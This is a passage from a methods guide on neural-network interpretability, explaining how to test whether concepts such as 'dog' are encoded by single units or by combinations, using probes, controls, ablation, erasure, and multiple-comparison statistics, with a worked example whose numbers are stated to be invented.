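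Transcoders did better at detecting word pairs such as "social security", which are a real version of the conjunction example. As in Gurnee and colleagues' design, half the passages contain both words together, a quarter lack the first word and a quarter lack the second. A neuron that perfectly detected one word and ignored the other would have an AUROC of 0.75. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the chosen neuron averaged 0.891, a set of eight neurons averaged 0.991, and a single transcoder feature reached 0.988.

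Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked what the chosen units respond to in ordinary text. For each of 1,500 word pairs, they found the passage that most strongly activated the best single unit. The passage contained the pair in 75.6% of cases for the transcoder and in almost none for the neurons. They warn that sparse probing can show high accuracy for a concept that the chosen unit doesn't represent. In another model, two transcoders had about the same AUROC, but the passages contained the pair in 2.6% of cases for one and 21.7% for the other. A high single-unit score for "dog" needs the same check, using the photographs that most strongly activate the unit from a large and varied set.

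Even for the same network and concept, the best-scoring number of features can depend on how the encoder works. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of sparse autoencoder on image and text representations. In a ReLU autoencoder, a feature is active whenever its own weighted sum is above zero. In a Top-K autoencoder, only the features with the highest sums are active, so whether a feature is active also depends on the others. They tested 15 concepts (ten image classes and five possible star ratings for reviews) and counted an input as an example of a concept only if all the chosen features were active. They scored this rule by F1, which is high only if the rule finds most of the true examples and produces few false positives.

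With ReLU autoencoders, 13 of the 15 concepts scored best with several features. For the tench, a kind of fish, five features raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.768. But for 12 of the 15 concepts, the best score from either kind of autoencoder came from a single Top-K feature. Zhang and colleagues explain this geometrically. A ReLU feature divides the space with one flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if all the other examples lie on the far side. A concept with neighbours all around it needs several boundaries. A Top-K feature has extra boundaries because it switches off wherever enough other features are stronger. Its score therefore depends on many other features, even though a plot of score against the number of features used would make the concept appear to need only one.

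The size of the learned set also matters. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) describe a feature for golden retrievers in a set of 3,072 learned from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. In a set of 12,288 from the same model, six features corresponded to that one, for details such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. They also ran sparse probes on CLIP features learned by seven methods, and scored the probes by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the top-ranked images nearly all show the right class. Going from one feature to five raised the average score from 0.52 to 0.55 with one method and from 0.24 to 0.50 with another, on the same network and image classes.

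## Testing whether the network uses the combination

Suppose a probe on eight units detects dogs much better than the best single unit, still does so on new backgrounds, and does poorly on control tasks. The probe can then read "dog" from those units, but the network's later layers may not use that information. The imaginary zebra probe could get equally good results in a network that classifies rooms and doesn't need to detect zebras. To find out what a network uses, researchers change some of its activations, run the remaining layers on the changed values, and measure the effect on the output.

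### What to change and what to measure

The test needs an output that should depend on the concept. ImageNet's labels include more than a hundred dog breeds, so the probabilities that a classifier gives them add up to a "dog" output. For conv5 of such a network, the procedure could be:

1. Choose in advance the outputs that should change (dog breeds) and those that should not (bridges, buses). Keep related animals in a separate group, because they may share units with dogs.
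2. On test images, remove the best single unit, then the k units of the sparse probe, then the direction of the dense probe. Restore the original activations before each change.
3. As controls, remove one random unit, k random units and some random directions.
4. After each change, run the later layers and record the accuracy for each group of outputs.
5. Train a new probe on the changed activations to see whether "dog" is still readable.

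To remove a direction w, one subtracts from the activations a at every position the part that lies along w:

a′ = a − (w·a / ‖w‖²) w.

Once a concept's direction is removed from the activations, the old probe gives every position the same score, but the removal also disturbs other concepts. If the zebra direction gives equal weight to stripes and legs, removing it changes the activations for striped wallpaper from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5). The room network may then recognise wallpaper less well, even though no layer uses the zebra direction. The test therefore has to compare this damage with the damage from removing the stripe unit and the leg unit separately.

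The controls should change the activations by about as much as the real intervention does. Activations usually vary less along a random direction than along a probe's direction, so removing the random direction does less damage for that reason alone. Random directions with similar variance, and random units with similar average activations, are better controls.

The value used to replace a unit's output also affects the result. In the earlier redundancy example, a threshold on the average of four noisy dog units is right 98% of the time. Replacing one unit's output with 0.5, its average when half the images show dogs, lowers accuracy to 96%. Replacing it with zero lowers accuracy to 93%. Both changes remove the same information, but zero also shifts the four-unit average downwards, so the network misses more dogs.

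*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) cites a further requirement from earlier work, that an intervention should test a prediction about the direction of the change. In the joint-coding example, removing the unit for dogs and sheep leaves only the one for dogs and cars, so the network should mistake dogs for cars. A general loss of accuracy would be much weaker evidence that the network combines the two units.

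Removing one unit at a time can hide a unit's role if another unit can take over. The table shows whether a network still detects dogs after losing one or both of two units.

| Units removed | Network needs both | Either unit is enough | Network uses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | No | No | Yes |

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two measures that separate these cases. They either keep a chosen set of neurons and fix all the others at their averages, or do the reverse. If m is the network's score on the output of interest, then

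faithfulness = (m with only the chosen set − m with none) / (m with all − m with none)

completeness = (m without the chosen set − m with none) / (m with all − m with none).

A set that contains every unit the network uses for a task has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. If the set contains only one of two such units, both measures are 1 when either unit is enough on its own and 0 when the network needs both.

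Arora and colleagues tested how the language model Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". About 200 neurons, counted once for each word position where they matter, were enough for near-perfect values on both measures. The model therefore uses many neurons for this choice. But both measures describe the set as a whole, so the total doesn't show how many of the neurons carry the same information.

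### Switching off units in vision networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units that respond most to one class are also the most important. They measured a unit's class selectivity, which has nothing to do with the selectivity of a probe, as

(average for its top class − average for the other classes) / (sum of the two averages).

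A unit's class selectivity is 0 if it responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) set each unit to zero and measured the loss on test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. They conclude that "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons with confusing responses.

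Their measure covers all classes at once, so it can miss a unit that matters greatly for only a few. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured the loss of accuracy on each class separately. They removed a conv5 unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

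The worst drop among 365 classes will look large for almost any change, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions as a baseline. They did this by rotating the layer, setting one coordinate to zero and rotating back. Removing a unit hurt its worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did, which is good evidence that the network uses individual units.

They also removed several units in turn, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing a random set had almost no effect. Random sets are an easy baseline because they weren't chosen for the damage they do. A greedy search through rotated coordinates would be a fairer baseline.

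The result shows that the network uses several units for each scene, but not that it spreads any one object over several units. It may use a bed unit, a lamp unit and a curtain unit to recognize a bedroom, just as it relied on several units for "ski resort". To test whether the network uses the combination for "bed", one would have to remove the units that a "bed" probe relies on and see whether accuracy on bedrooms falls more than it does when only the bed unit is removed. Neither study removed a combination that a probe had learned.

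Training can also hide the importance of a unit. Zhou and colleagues retrained the scene network with dropout on conv5, which switched off a random half of that layer's units at each step. Removing any one unit then did far less damage to the class it affected most. Morcos and colleagues had suggested that a network can guard against dropout by copying information to other units. So if removing the best dog unit from a network trained this way has little effect, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the unit.

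Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, give redundancy as one reason why removing single units can mislead. They instead trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that the networks did not need selective units to perform well, and that in some cases learning them made performance worse. This shows that a network can do without selective units if training discourages them, but a network trained without the penalty may still rely on the ones it has.

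### Shifting activations instead of removing them

In their ranking experiments, Antverg and Belinkov tested which neurons help a probe. They then tested which ones M-BERT uses to predict words, by changing the top-ranked neurons in layers 2, 7 and 12 and recording the model's new predictions in English, Spanish and French.

In most cases, about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, could be set to zero without raising the error rate. When errors appeared, the model mostly produced common words such as "and", and eventually punctuation.

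They then tried to change one attribute of a word and leave the rest alone. To turn present tense into past, they shifted each chosen neuron by a multiple of the difference between its average activations for past and present words. The multiple fell from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the last. The intervention succeeded if "makes" became "made". It failed if "makes" became "make", which has the wrong form, or "prepared", which is a different verb.

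For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons produced the intended change in 37% of predictions and errors of any kind in 49%. Zeroing the same 50 neurons produced errors in 1% of predictions and no intended changes. The next table gives the results for layer 12 at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping.

| Attribute | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Ranking by class means |
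|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% with 60 neurons | 41% with 120 | 46% with 30 |
| Spanish number | 23% with 150 | 16% with 140 | 40% with 80 |
| Spanish gender | 26% with 130 | 16% with 110 | 35% with 60 |

Ranking by class means had usually given the lowest probe accuracy, but here it mostly produced more of the intended changes with fewer neurons. The Gaussian ranking, which had been best for small probes, did worst. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a probe can read only partly overlaps with the information the model uses.

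However, the comparison favours ranking by class means, because this ranking puts first the neurons whose averages differ most between classes, and the intervention shifts those neurons furthest. A fairer test would give each ranking the same total change. The experiment is still good evidence that a method's probe score doesn't predict how well its chosen neurons control the output, since the Gaussian ranking also did worse than the linear one in most cases.

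In a vision network, one could shift the chosen units' activations from their average on dogs towards their average on cats. If the network uses these units to tell dogs from cats, it should then label a dog in a photograph as a kind of cat instead of a dog breed, but still recognize a ball in the same photograph. Shifts of up to eight times the normal difference can produce activations that the later layers have never received, so trying several sizes is worthwhile.

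### Removing everything a linear probe can find

A shift changes only some of the information about a concept. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried to remove all the information that a linear probe could use. They trained a probe on BERT's activations, removed the directions it used, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the remaining activations.

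Removing many directions damages the network regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly, which was easy because the input included the word itself.

| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
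|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The results for phrase boundaries show most clearly that a network may not use information a probe can read. Probes found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing this information slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it in an earlier layer. When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5. Whether a network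 uses a concept can therefore depend on the layer and the task.

The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence, because removing 738 of 768 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also tried giving the removed labels back to the model and retraining its output layer. This restored accuracy to 92.7% for the detailed parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing the directions for grammatical relations had evidently destroyed other information too. Researchers could use the same check to test whether an intervention on "dog" also removed "grass".

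They report almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction (0.085, p = 0.87). This is weak evidence because it covers only six properties, and the result depends on how one scores the probe. Always guessing the most common label is right for 86% of words in the named-entity task but only 11% in the grammatical-relations task. Subtracting these rates from the probe's accuracy raises the rank correlation with the fall in word prediction to about 0.77. The phrase-boundary result is a better reason to doubt that a high probe score means the network uses the property.

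### Why removing one direction is not enough

Many researchers remove only the direction that the probe found. If the output barely changes, they conclude that the network doesn't need the concept. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained a new probe on the changed activations to check whether removing that direction removes the concept at all.

The study used small sequence models of five kinds, including transformers and Mamba, a design that updates an internal state as it reads. Each had four layers of 128 activations and learned one of three tasks:

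- In Parity, the model reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- In S₃, it tracks the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements.
- In Dyck-2, it counts how deeply the brackets are nested at each point.

Every model had to track the probed information to solve its task. There were 60 training runs, four for each pairing of model and task. After Jiang removed one direction, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old probe's in 58 of the runs. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 in a transformer trained on Dyck-2 and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in a Mamba trained on Parity.

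Jiang explains this with two activations that both equal the answer y, so that h = (y, y). If the probe reads only the first, removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. If the later layers also read the first, the output collapses, although y is still available. If they read the second, the output doesn't change, although they use y. The size of the drop in performance therefore doesn't show whether the network needs the information.

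The outcome depends on which direction one removes. With an L2 penalty, the probe would give both activations equal weight, and removing that direction would leave (0, 0). More generally, for a concept that is either present or absent, one can remove the direction between the average activations with and without it. The two averages are then equal, so on those same images no linear probe trained by least squares or logistic regression can do better than predicting a constant. This removes only one direction, but if dogs usually appear on grass, it removes part of "grass" too. One should still check the result with a new probe on held-out images.

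Jiang instead removed directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had done, up to a limit of 100. The table gives the average share of above-chance task accuracy that the models lost.

| Task and model | Directions removed | Loss from the probes' directions | Loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 95% | 0.1% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 46% | 0% |
| S₃, transformer | 96 | 97% | 4% |
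| Dyck-2, transformer | 32 | 83% | 4% |
| Dyck-2, transformer | 100 | 93% | 59% |
| Dyck-2, LSTM | 32 | 57% | 28% |

On Parity and S₃, removing one direction lowered performance by at most 4.9%, but removing more of the information nearly always destroyed performance. The one-direction test alone could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the models didn't use the information. The control has to remove the same number of directions, because removing many random directions also does damage. On Dyck-2, removing 32 of 128 directions at random reduces the transformer's above-chance accuracy by 4%, and removing 100 reduces it by 59%.

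The longer procedure still didn't always erase the information. Only three of the 15 pairings of model and task had every run reach chance before the limit. In LSTMs trained on Parity, a new probe was still right 86% of the time after 100 removals. The models had lost nearly all their task accuracy by then, but that drop doesn't prove that they failed because parity was missing. In one Mamba run on Parity, 23 removals brought the probe down to 51%, near the 50% expected by chance, and the model still solved the task. It may have used parity in a form that a linear probe can't read, or it may not have needed parity in that layer.

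Erasure was harder in larger models. Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on Parity and removed up to 256 of 768 directions. Pythia lost 71% of its above-chance accuracy and Mamba lost 89%, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% when random directions were removed. But across the fine-tuned models, only four of 16 runs fell to chance accuracy.

In Pythia-160M trained on Dyck-2, probe accuracy peaked at 98.8% in layer 11, but removing the probe's direction lowered the output most in layer 7, by 30 points. Researchers who choose a layer for its high combination score may therefore be looking in the wrong layer when they test whether the network uses the combination.

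None of these models processes images, but the check requires only one extra probe and applies directly to a score gap. A vision layer with redundant dog units might keep "dog" readable after losing its best unit, its eight best units or the probe's direction. A small change in the output would then be little evidence of whether the network uses "dog".

### The 2026 dispute over neurons

Joint coding requires some later part of the network to read the combination. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata wrote that a well-known example from the vision network InceptionV1 does not meet this condition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found a car feature that appeared to spread over several unrelated dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata wrote that they had misread the circuit, because "nothing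 reads that combination", and that no one had published a second circuit of the same kind.

If that is right, a "car" probe could score higher by using these dog neurons even if the network doesn't use them to detect cars. The probe would then have assembled the combination itself. But the correction concerns one circuit in one network. It removes an important example of joint coding but doesn't show how common joint coding is, and a search for neurons that use the combination can miss those that each respond only weakly.

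Cammarata also retrained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. One neuron might cover many kinds of car in the smaller versions, while separate neurons covered specific kinds in the larger ones. The score gap for the label "car" could therefore grow with network size even if every neuron has one clear meaning, as in the earlier breeds example.

The rest of the dispute concerns language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B (a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job. They also don't measure how many neurons a given concept needs.

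*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" for two inputs that have little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap tested such accounts of what a neuron contributes by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.

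They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. This fits redundancy at least as well as distributed encoding. If a fact needed all of its 20 neurons, removing one would break it, whereas a fact with 20 independent routes would survive until all of them were blocked. Shone and Dunlap describe several paths to the same fact. However, a fact that depends on the sum of many small contributions could also survive the loss of a few, so the number of neurons alone can't distinguish redundancy from distributed encoding.

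Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B they studied, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026) on the forum LessWrong, used the same 2.9% limit to measure how many neurons 23 language models need for each token (a word or piece of a word). In all four families of standard models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. In the other three families, the number grew by a factor of between 1.4 and about 6.

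This count covers everything the model needs to predict a token, including grammar, facts and style, so it doesn't measure how many neurons encode any one concept. A larger model may use more concepts, divide them more finely or keep more copies. The limit is also stricter for larger models in absolute terms, because they start with a lower loss. The method keeps the most strongly activated neurons, so it may drop weakly active neurons that matter and keep stronger ones that don't.

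Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons because they measured the choice between two verb forms and left the other neurons at their average activations. A test of "dog" in a vision network should be similarly narrow and count only the units that affect the network's dog outputs. A count of all the units needed to classify a photograph would also include those for grass, sky and everything else in the photograph.

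## A worked comparison from data split to verdict

Suppose a researcher wants to know how one layer of an image classifier represents "dog". The layer has 256 units, and the classifier's labels include many dog breeds. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The researcher splits 800 photographs of dogs into 400 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. Each set also includes ten photographs without dogs for every photograph of a dog, and near-duplicates stay in the same set. The researcher uses the training images to choose the best unit, set its threshold and fit the dense probe's weights. The researcher then uses the validation images to choose the penalty on large weights, and the test images only to compute the final scores. The dense probe takes raw activations as input.

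| Test | Best unit (IoU) | Dense probe (IoU) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, top 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Tuned threshold | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| False concept, average of 20 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Untrained network, average of 20 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Rotated layer, average of 20 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Dogs on new backgrounds | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

### Threshold and control task

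The raw gap of 0.18 could come from joint coding, redundancy, assembly by the probe, context, or the unit's fixed threshold. Tuning the threshold raises the unit's score to 0.16 and cuts the gap to 0.12, so a third of the raw gap came from the threshold. The other four explanations could still account for the remaining 0.12.

For the control task, the researcher builds 20 false concepts from unrelated classes and repeats the whole procedure on each. Selectivity is 0.16 − 0.03 = 0.13 for the unit and 0.28 − 0.09 = 0.19 for the probe, a difference of 0.06. This difference is only a guide to how much of the 0.12 gap between their original scores comes from the network's coding, partly because a union of classes favours the probe by construction.

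The result also depends on whether the probe's gain is measured by subtraction or as a ratio, and nothing about IoU makes subtraction the right choice. The probe scores 0.12 higher than the unit on dogs and only 0.06 higher on the false concepts, but its score is 1.75 times the unit's on dogs and 3 times the unit's on the false concepts.

A gap can also appear when the extra units add no information. Suppose unit A equals 0, 1 or 2 equally often, an image shows a dog exactly when A is 1, and unit B always equals A². The best threshold on either unit is right for two thirds of the images. The combination 2A − B equals 1 for dogs and 0 otherwise, so a probe with both units is always right, even though A determines B. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for probes that predict whether a vision transformer's answer is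 correct.

They also measured how often such false gains occur. One probe received the network's confidence, and another also received routing signals, which describe how the network passed information between its parts. They drew the labels at random with probabilities that depended only on the confidence, so the routing signals could not add anything. Even though both versions had the same number of inputs, a probe with one hidden layer appeared to gain from the routing signals in 308 of 600 tests, while a linear probe never did.

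Liang and colleagues traced the false gains to how the software chose which stage of training to keep. It kept the stage with the best validation accuracy, but the comparison used log loss, which depends on the predicted probabilities. When they chose the stage by log loss instead, the false gains fell from 50 in 120 tests to none. However, the corrected comparison also missed a weak real signal they had planted, in all 20 runs of each of two settings. A controlled gap near zero is therefore weak evidence that the other units add nothing.

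After the control task, all four explanations are still possible for "dog". The difference of 0.06 makes it less likely that the probe's flexibility explains everything, but the probe's low score on the false concepts makes this a weak test.

### Untrained network, rotation and new backgrounds

The researcher next repeats the comparison on 20 untrained copies of the network, each with different random weights. The largest gap among them is 0.06, well below 0.12. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formula for turning such a comparison into a p-value:

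p = (1 + number of untrained networks with at least the observed value) / (1 + number of untrained networks).

Here p = 1/21, or about 0.048, the lowest value possible with 20 networks. The paper is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analysis found apparent responses. The paper also compared a trained BERT with 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin in every trained layer, but no layer's result differed significantly from those of the random copies.

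In the example, the comparison with untrained networks makes it unlikely that the probe builds its dog detector from raw image statistics. The probe could still build one from features that the trained network learned for other purposes. Joint coding, redundancy and context also remain possible explanations for the combination's higher score.

Over 20 random rotations, the best coordinate averages 0.07 and never exceeds 0.09, while the best original unit scores 0.16. Training has therefore partly aligned at least one unit with dogs. This leaves every explanation of the gap open, because the dense probe scores 0.28 with or without rotation.

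Placing the test dogs on new backgrounds lowers both scores slightly and leaves a gap of 0.11, so context explains little of it. The remaining explanations are joint coding, redundancy and assembly from learned features.

### Adding units one at a time

The researcher then limits the probe to k units, choosing and refitting them for each k.

| Units allowed (k) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
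| Chosen units | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Chosen coordinates after rotation | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Random units | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

Eight units recover 0.11 of the 0.12 gap. Both joint coding and noisy copies of the best unit could produce this curve, so the researcher looks at the individual units. The second unit scores 0.08 alone and adds 0.05 to the first unit's score, whereas a copy of the best unit would score close to 0.16 alone. The researcher also retrains the probe on each of the 70 sets of four drawn from the eight units, and the scores range from 0.11 to 0.25. If the units were interchangeable copies, all the sets would score about the same.

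Redundancy is therefore not the main explanation, though there may be a few weak copies among the eight. Joint coding and assembly from learned features both remain possible explanations, and further probing can't separate them.

### Removing the unit and the combination

The researcher removes different parts of the layer's activations, runs the rest of the network, and measures its accuracy on three groups of labels.

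| Removed | Dog breeds | Other animals | Buses and bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 71% | 74% |
| Best unit | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| Eight units of the sparse probe | 41% | 63% | 73% |
| Eight random units, average of 20 sets | 68% | 69% | 72% |
| Dense probe's direction | 49% | 67% | 74% |
| Random direction, average of 20 | 69% | 70% | 73% |

The random units and directions match the real ones in average activation and variance. Several random draws are necessary because a single draw can be badly unrepresentative. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing one random set of components from the language model Pythia 1B raised the measured score from 4% to 36%, but the average across eight further random sets was only 8%.

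Removing the best unit lowers the score on dog breeds by 8 points, and removing all eight lowers it by 29. But the eight units also matter for other animals, so the network might use them only as separate features, such as fur and muzzles. Removing the probe's direction is a better test of the combination. This lowers the score by 21 points on dog breeds and 4 on other animals, and doesn't change it on buses and bridges. If later layers used only general animal features, the score on other animals should have fallen about as much as the score on dog breeds.

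The researcher concludes that several units in this layer jointly code "dog" and that later layers use the combination to name breeds, but can't say how much of the 0.12 gap is due to joint coding. A new probe still detects dogs with an IoU of 0.11 after the removal, so the 21-point loss may understate how much the network relies on information about dogs.

If removing the direction had caused a drop of only 1 point, the remaining 0.11 would not have established whether the network uses this layer's information about dogs.

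### Result patterns and the conclusions they permit

| Results | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The gap disappears when the unit gets a tuned threshold | The threshold caused the gap. One unit detects the concept about as well as the probe does. |
| The gap is no larger than in untrained networks | The gap is no evidence of distributed encoding, although the trained network may still use it. |
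| The gap largely disappears on new backgrounds | The combination gained mostly from context. |
| The best unit scores no higher than the best rotated coordinate, but the dense probe scores well | The layer contains the concept, but its units match it no better than random directions do. |
| The gap grows smoothly with k, several units score almost as high as the best, and the choice among them hardly matters | The units are largely redundant, and the combination gains by averaging out noise. |
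| A few particular units account for the gap, and removing their combination harms the concept's outputs far more than the controls do | Several units code the concept jointly, and the network uses the combination. |
| The gap is large after all controls, but removing the combination has no effect on the output | A probe can read the concept from several units. Whether the network uses it remains open if a new probe can still find it. |
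| The gap is small, but many units score almost as high as the best | One unit is enough to detect the concept, but it is not the network's only detector. |
| The combination scores lower than the unit | The probe probably had too few images or trained badly. The result says little about coding. |

A large controlled gap can occur with no effect on the output, as it did for phrase boundaries in BERT, so neither result is a reason to ignore the other.

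When many units detect dogs and share most of their noise, a combination of them may score only slightly higher than the best one alone. This small gap is easy to mistake for a sign of a single dedicated unit. But removing the best unit may have no effect, because the others still detect dogs.

Switching units on can reveal effects that removing them misses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of two units, A and B, that both copy the input, and an output that is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing one unit never changes the output. But if the input is 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1, and so does setting B to 1. In an image network, one could take photographs without dogs and raise a dog unit to the value it usually has when a dog is present. If the network then names a dog breed, raising that unit alone is enough to produce that answer. In larger networks, a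 unit may matter only in some contexts, so it is harder to know which changes to try.

### From one concept to hundreds

A claim about a whole layer requires testing many concepts. For each concept, the researcher should subtract the single-unit score from the combination score and analyse the differences. Comparing two separate averages would mix the gap with the much larger variation in difficulty across concepts.

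A Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring sign, and checks whether the positive ones have higher ranks overall than the negative ones. Antverg and Belinkov used it to compare probes and rankings over their 156 configurations. The test assumes the differences are independent, but "dog", "muzzle" and "paw" appear in the same photographs. Mehrafarin and Konstas faced a similar problem when they tested each of their 25 probes on all the other tasks, because many of the scores shared a task. To test whether probes transfer better between tasks of the same type, they shuffled the type labels among whole tasks. None of 100,000 shuffles gave as large a difference as the real labels. To compare gaps for objects and materials, one could likewise keep related concepts together when shuffling.

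The share of concepts on which the combination wins is easy to read but depends on how one counts ties. Fong and Vedaldi count ties as successes for the combination in the percentages they report. In their supplement, the best conv1 unit for several concepts has an IoU of 0.0000, so a combination that also scored zero would count as a success. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately is clearer.

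A bootstrap estimates how much a gap depends on the particular test images. It draws images from the test set with replacement to make a new set of the same size, then computes both scores on it. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form an interval. Both scores must use the same draw each time, as in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), so that an unusually hard set of images lowers both.

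This interval treats the chosen unit and the probe's weights as fixed. Including the uncertainty in choosing them would require resampling the training images too and repeating the search. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this in the other direction, from unit to concept. They resampled images 100 times, recorded which concept *Network Dissection* assigned to each unit, and listed the most frequent concepts until these covered at least 95 of the runs. A similar list of the best units for "dog" would show how stable the choice of unit is. A long list may mean that the units are redundant or that there are too few images to tell them apart.

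Controls that use false concepts, untrained networks or rotations all need several random draws, though the number required varies. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), untrained ResNet and VGG networks varied more across sets of random weights than an untrained vision transformer did.

The controls also need the same procedure as the real task. Mehrafarin and Konstas split the data the same way for both, but for the controls they reused the penalty they had chosen for the real labels. Choosing a penalty for the control labels might have raised the control scores a little and lowered the selectivity. They also report every task separately, which shows that one of their 50 probes scored slightly below its position control, a result the average would have hidden.

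More test images can't replace training more networks. *Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification* (2026) compares classifiers for pictures from a swallowable camera. One difference was highly significant frame by frame (p < 0.0001), but the interval for its average over six training runs included zero (−0.005 to +0.032). Test images are enough to support a claim about one trained AlexNet, but a claim about AlexNets in general requires training several from different starting weights.

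If a researcher tests 682 concepts at p < 0.05 and none has a real gap, about 34 will still appear to have one. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/682, or about 0.00007. A comparison with random networks would need at least 13,639 networks to produce a p-value that low.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the concepts that pass, rather than the chance of any false positive. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last one at or below 0.05 × its rank / 682, and accepts all concepts up to that point. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048, so nothing passes unless at least 650 concepts reach it. With 100 networks, 136 concepts at the lowest possible p-value are enough.

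Neither correction covers choices the researcher made during the analysis. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, corrects for all 290 of its tests but notes that its authors chose the analyses after seeing results. The same problem would arise for a score gap if a researcher tried five layers and three kinds of probe, then corrected only for the concepts tested with the best pairing of layer and probe.

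**Rare and small concepts.** Yan and colleagues derive a limit on the error of an IoU estimate when each image counts as a single yes or no. If N images either contain the concept or activate the unit, then with 95% confidence the error is at most

√(ln(40) / 2N).

The limit is 0.30 for 20 images, 0.10 for 200 and 0.03 for 2,000. Allowing for a search through 256 units raises the limit for 200 images to 0.15. Actual errors are usually smaller, but a gap of 0.12 can still mean little for a concept with few images.

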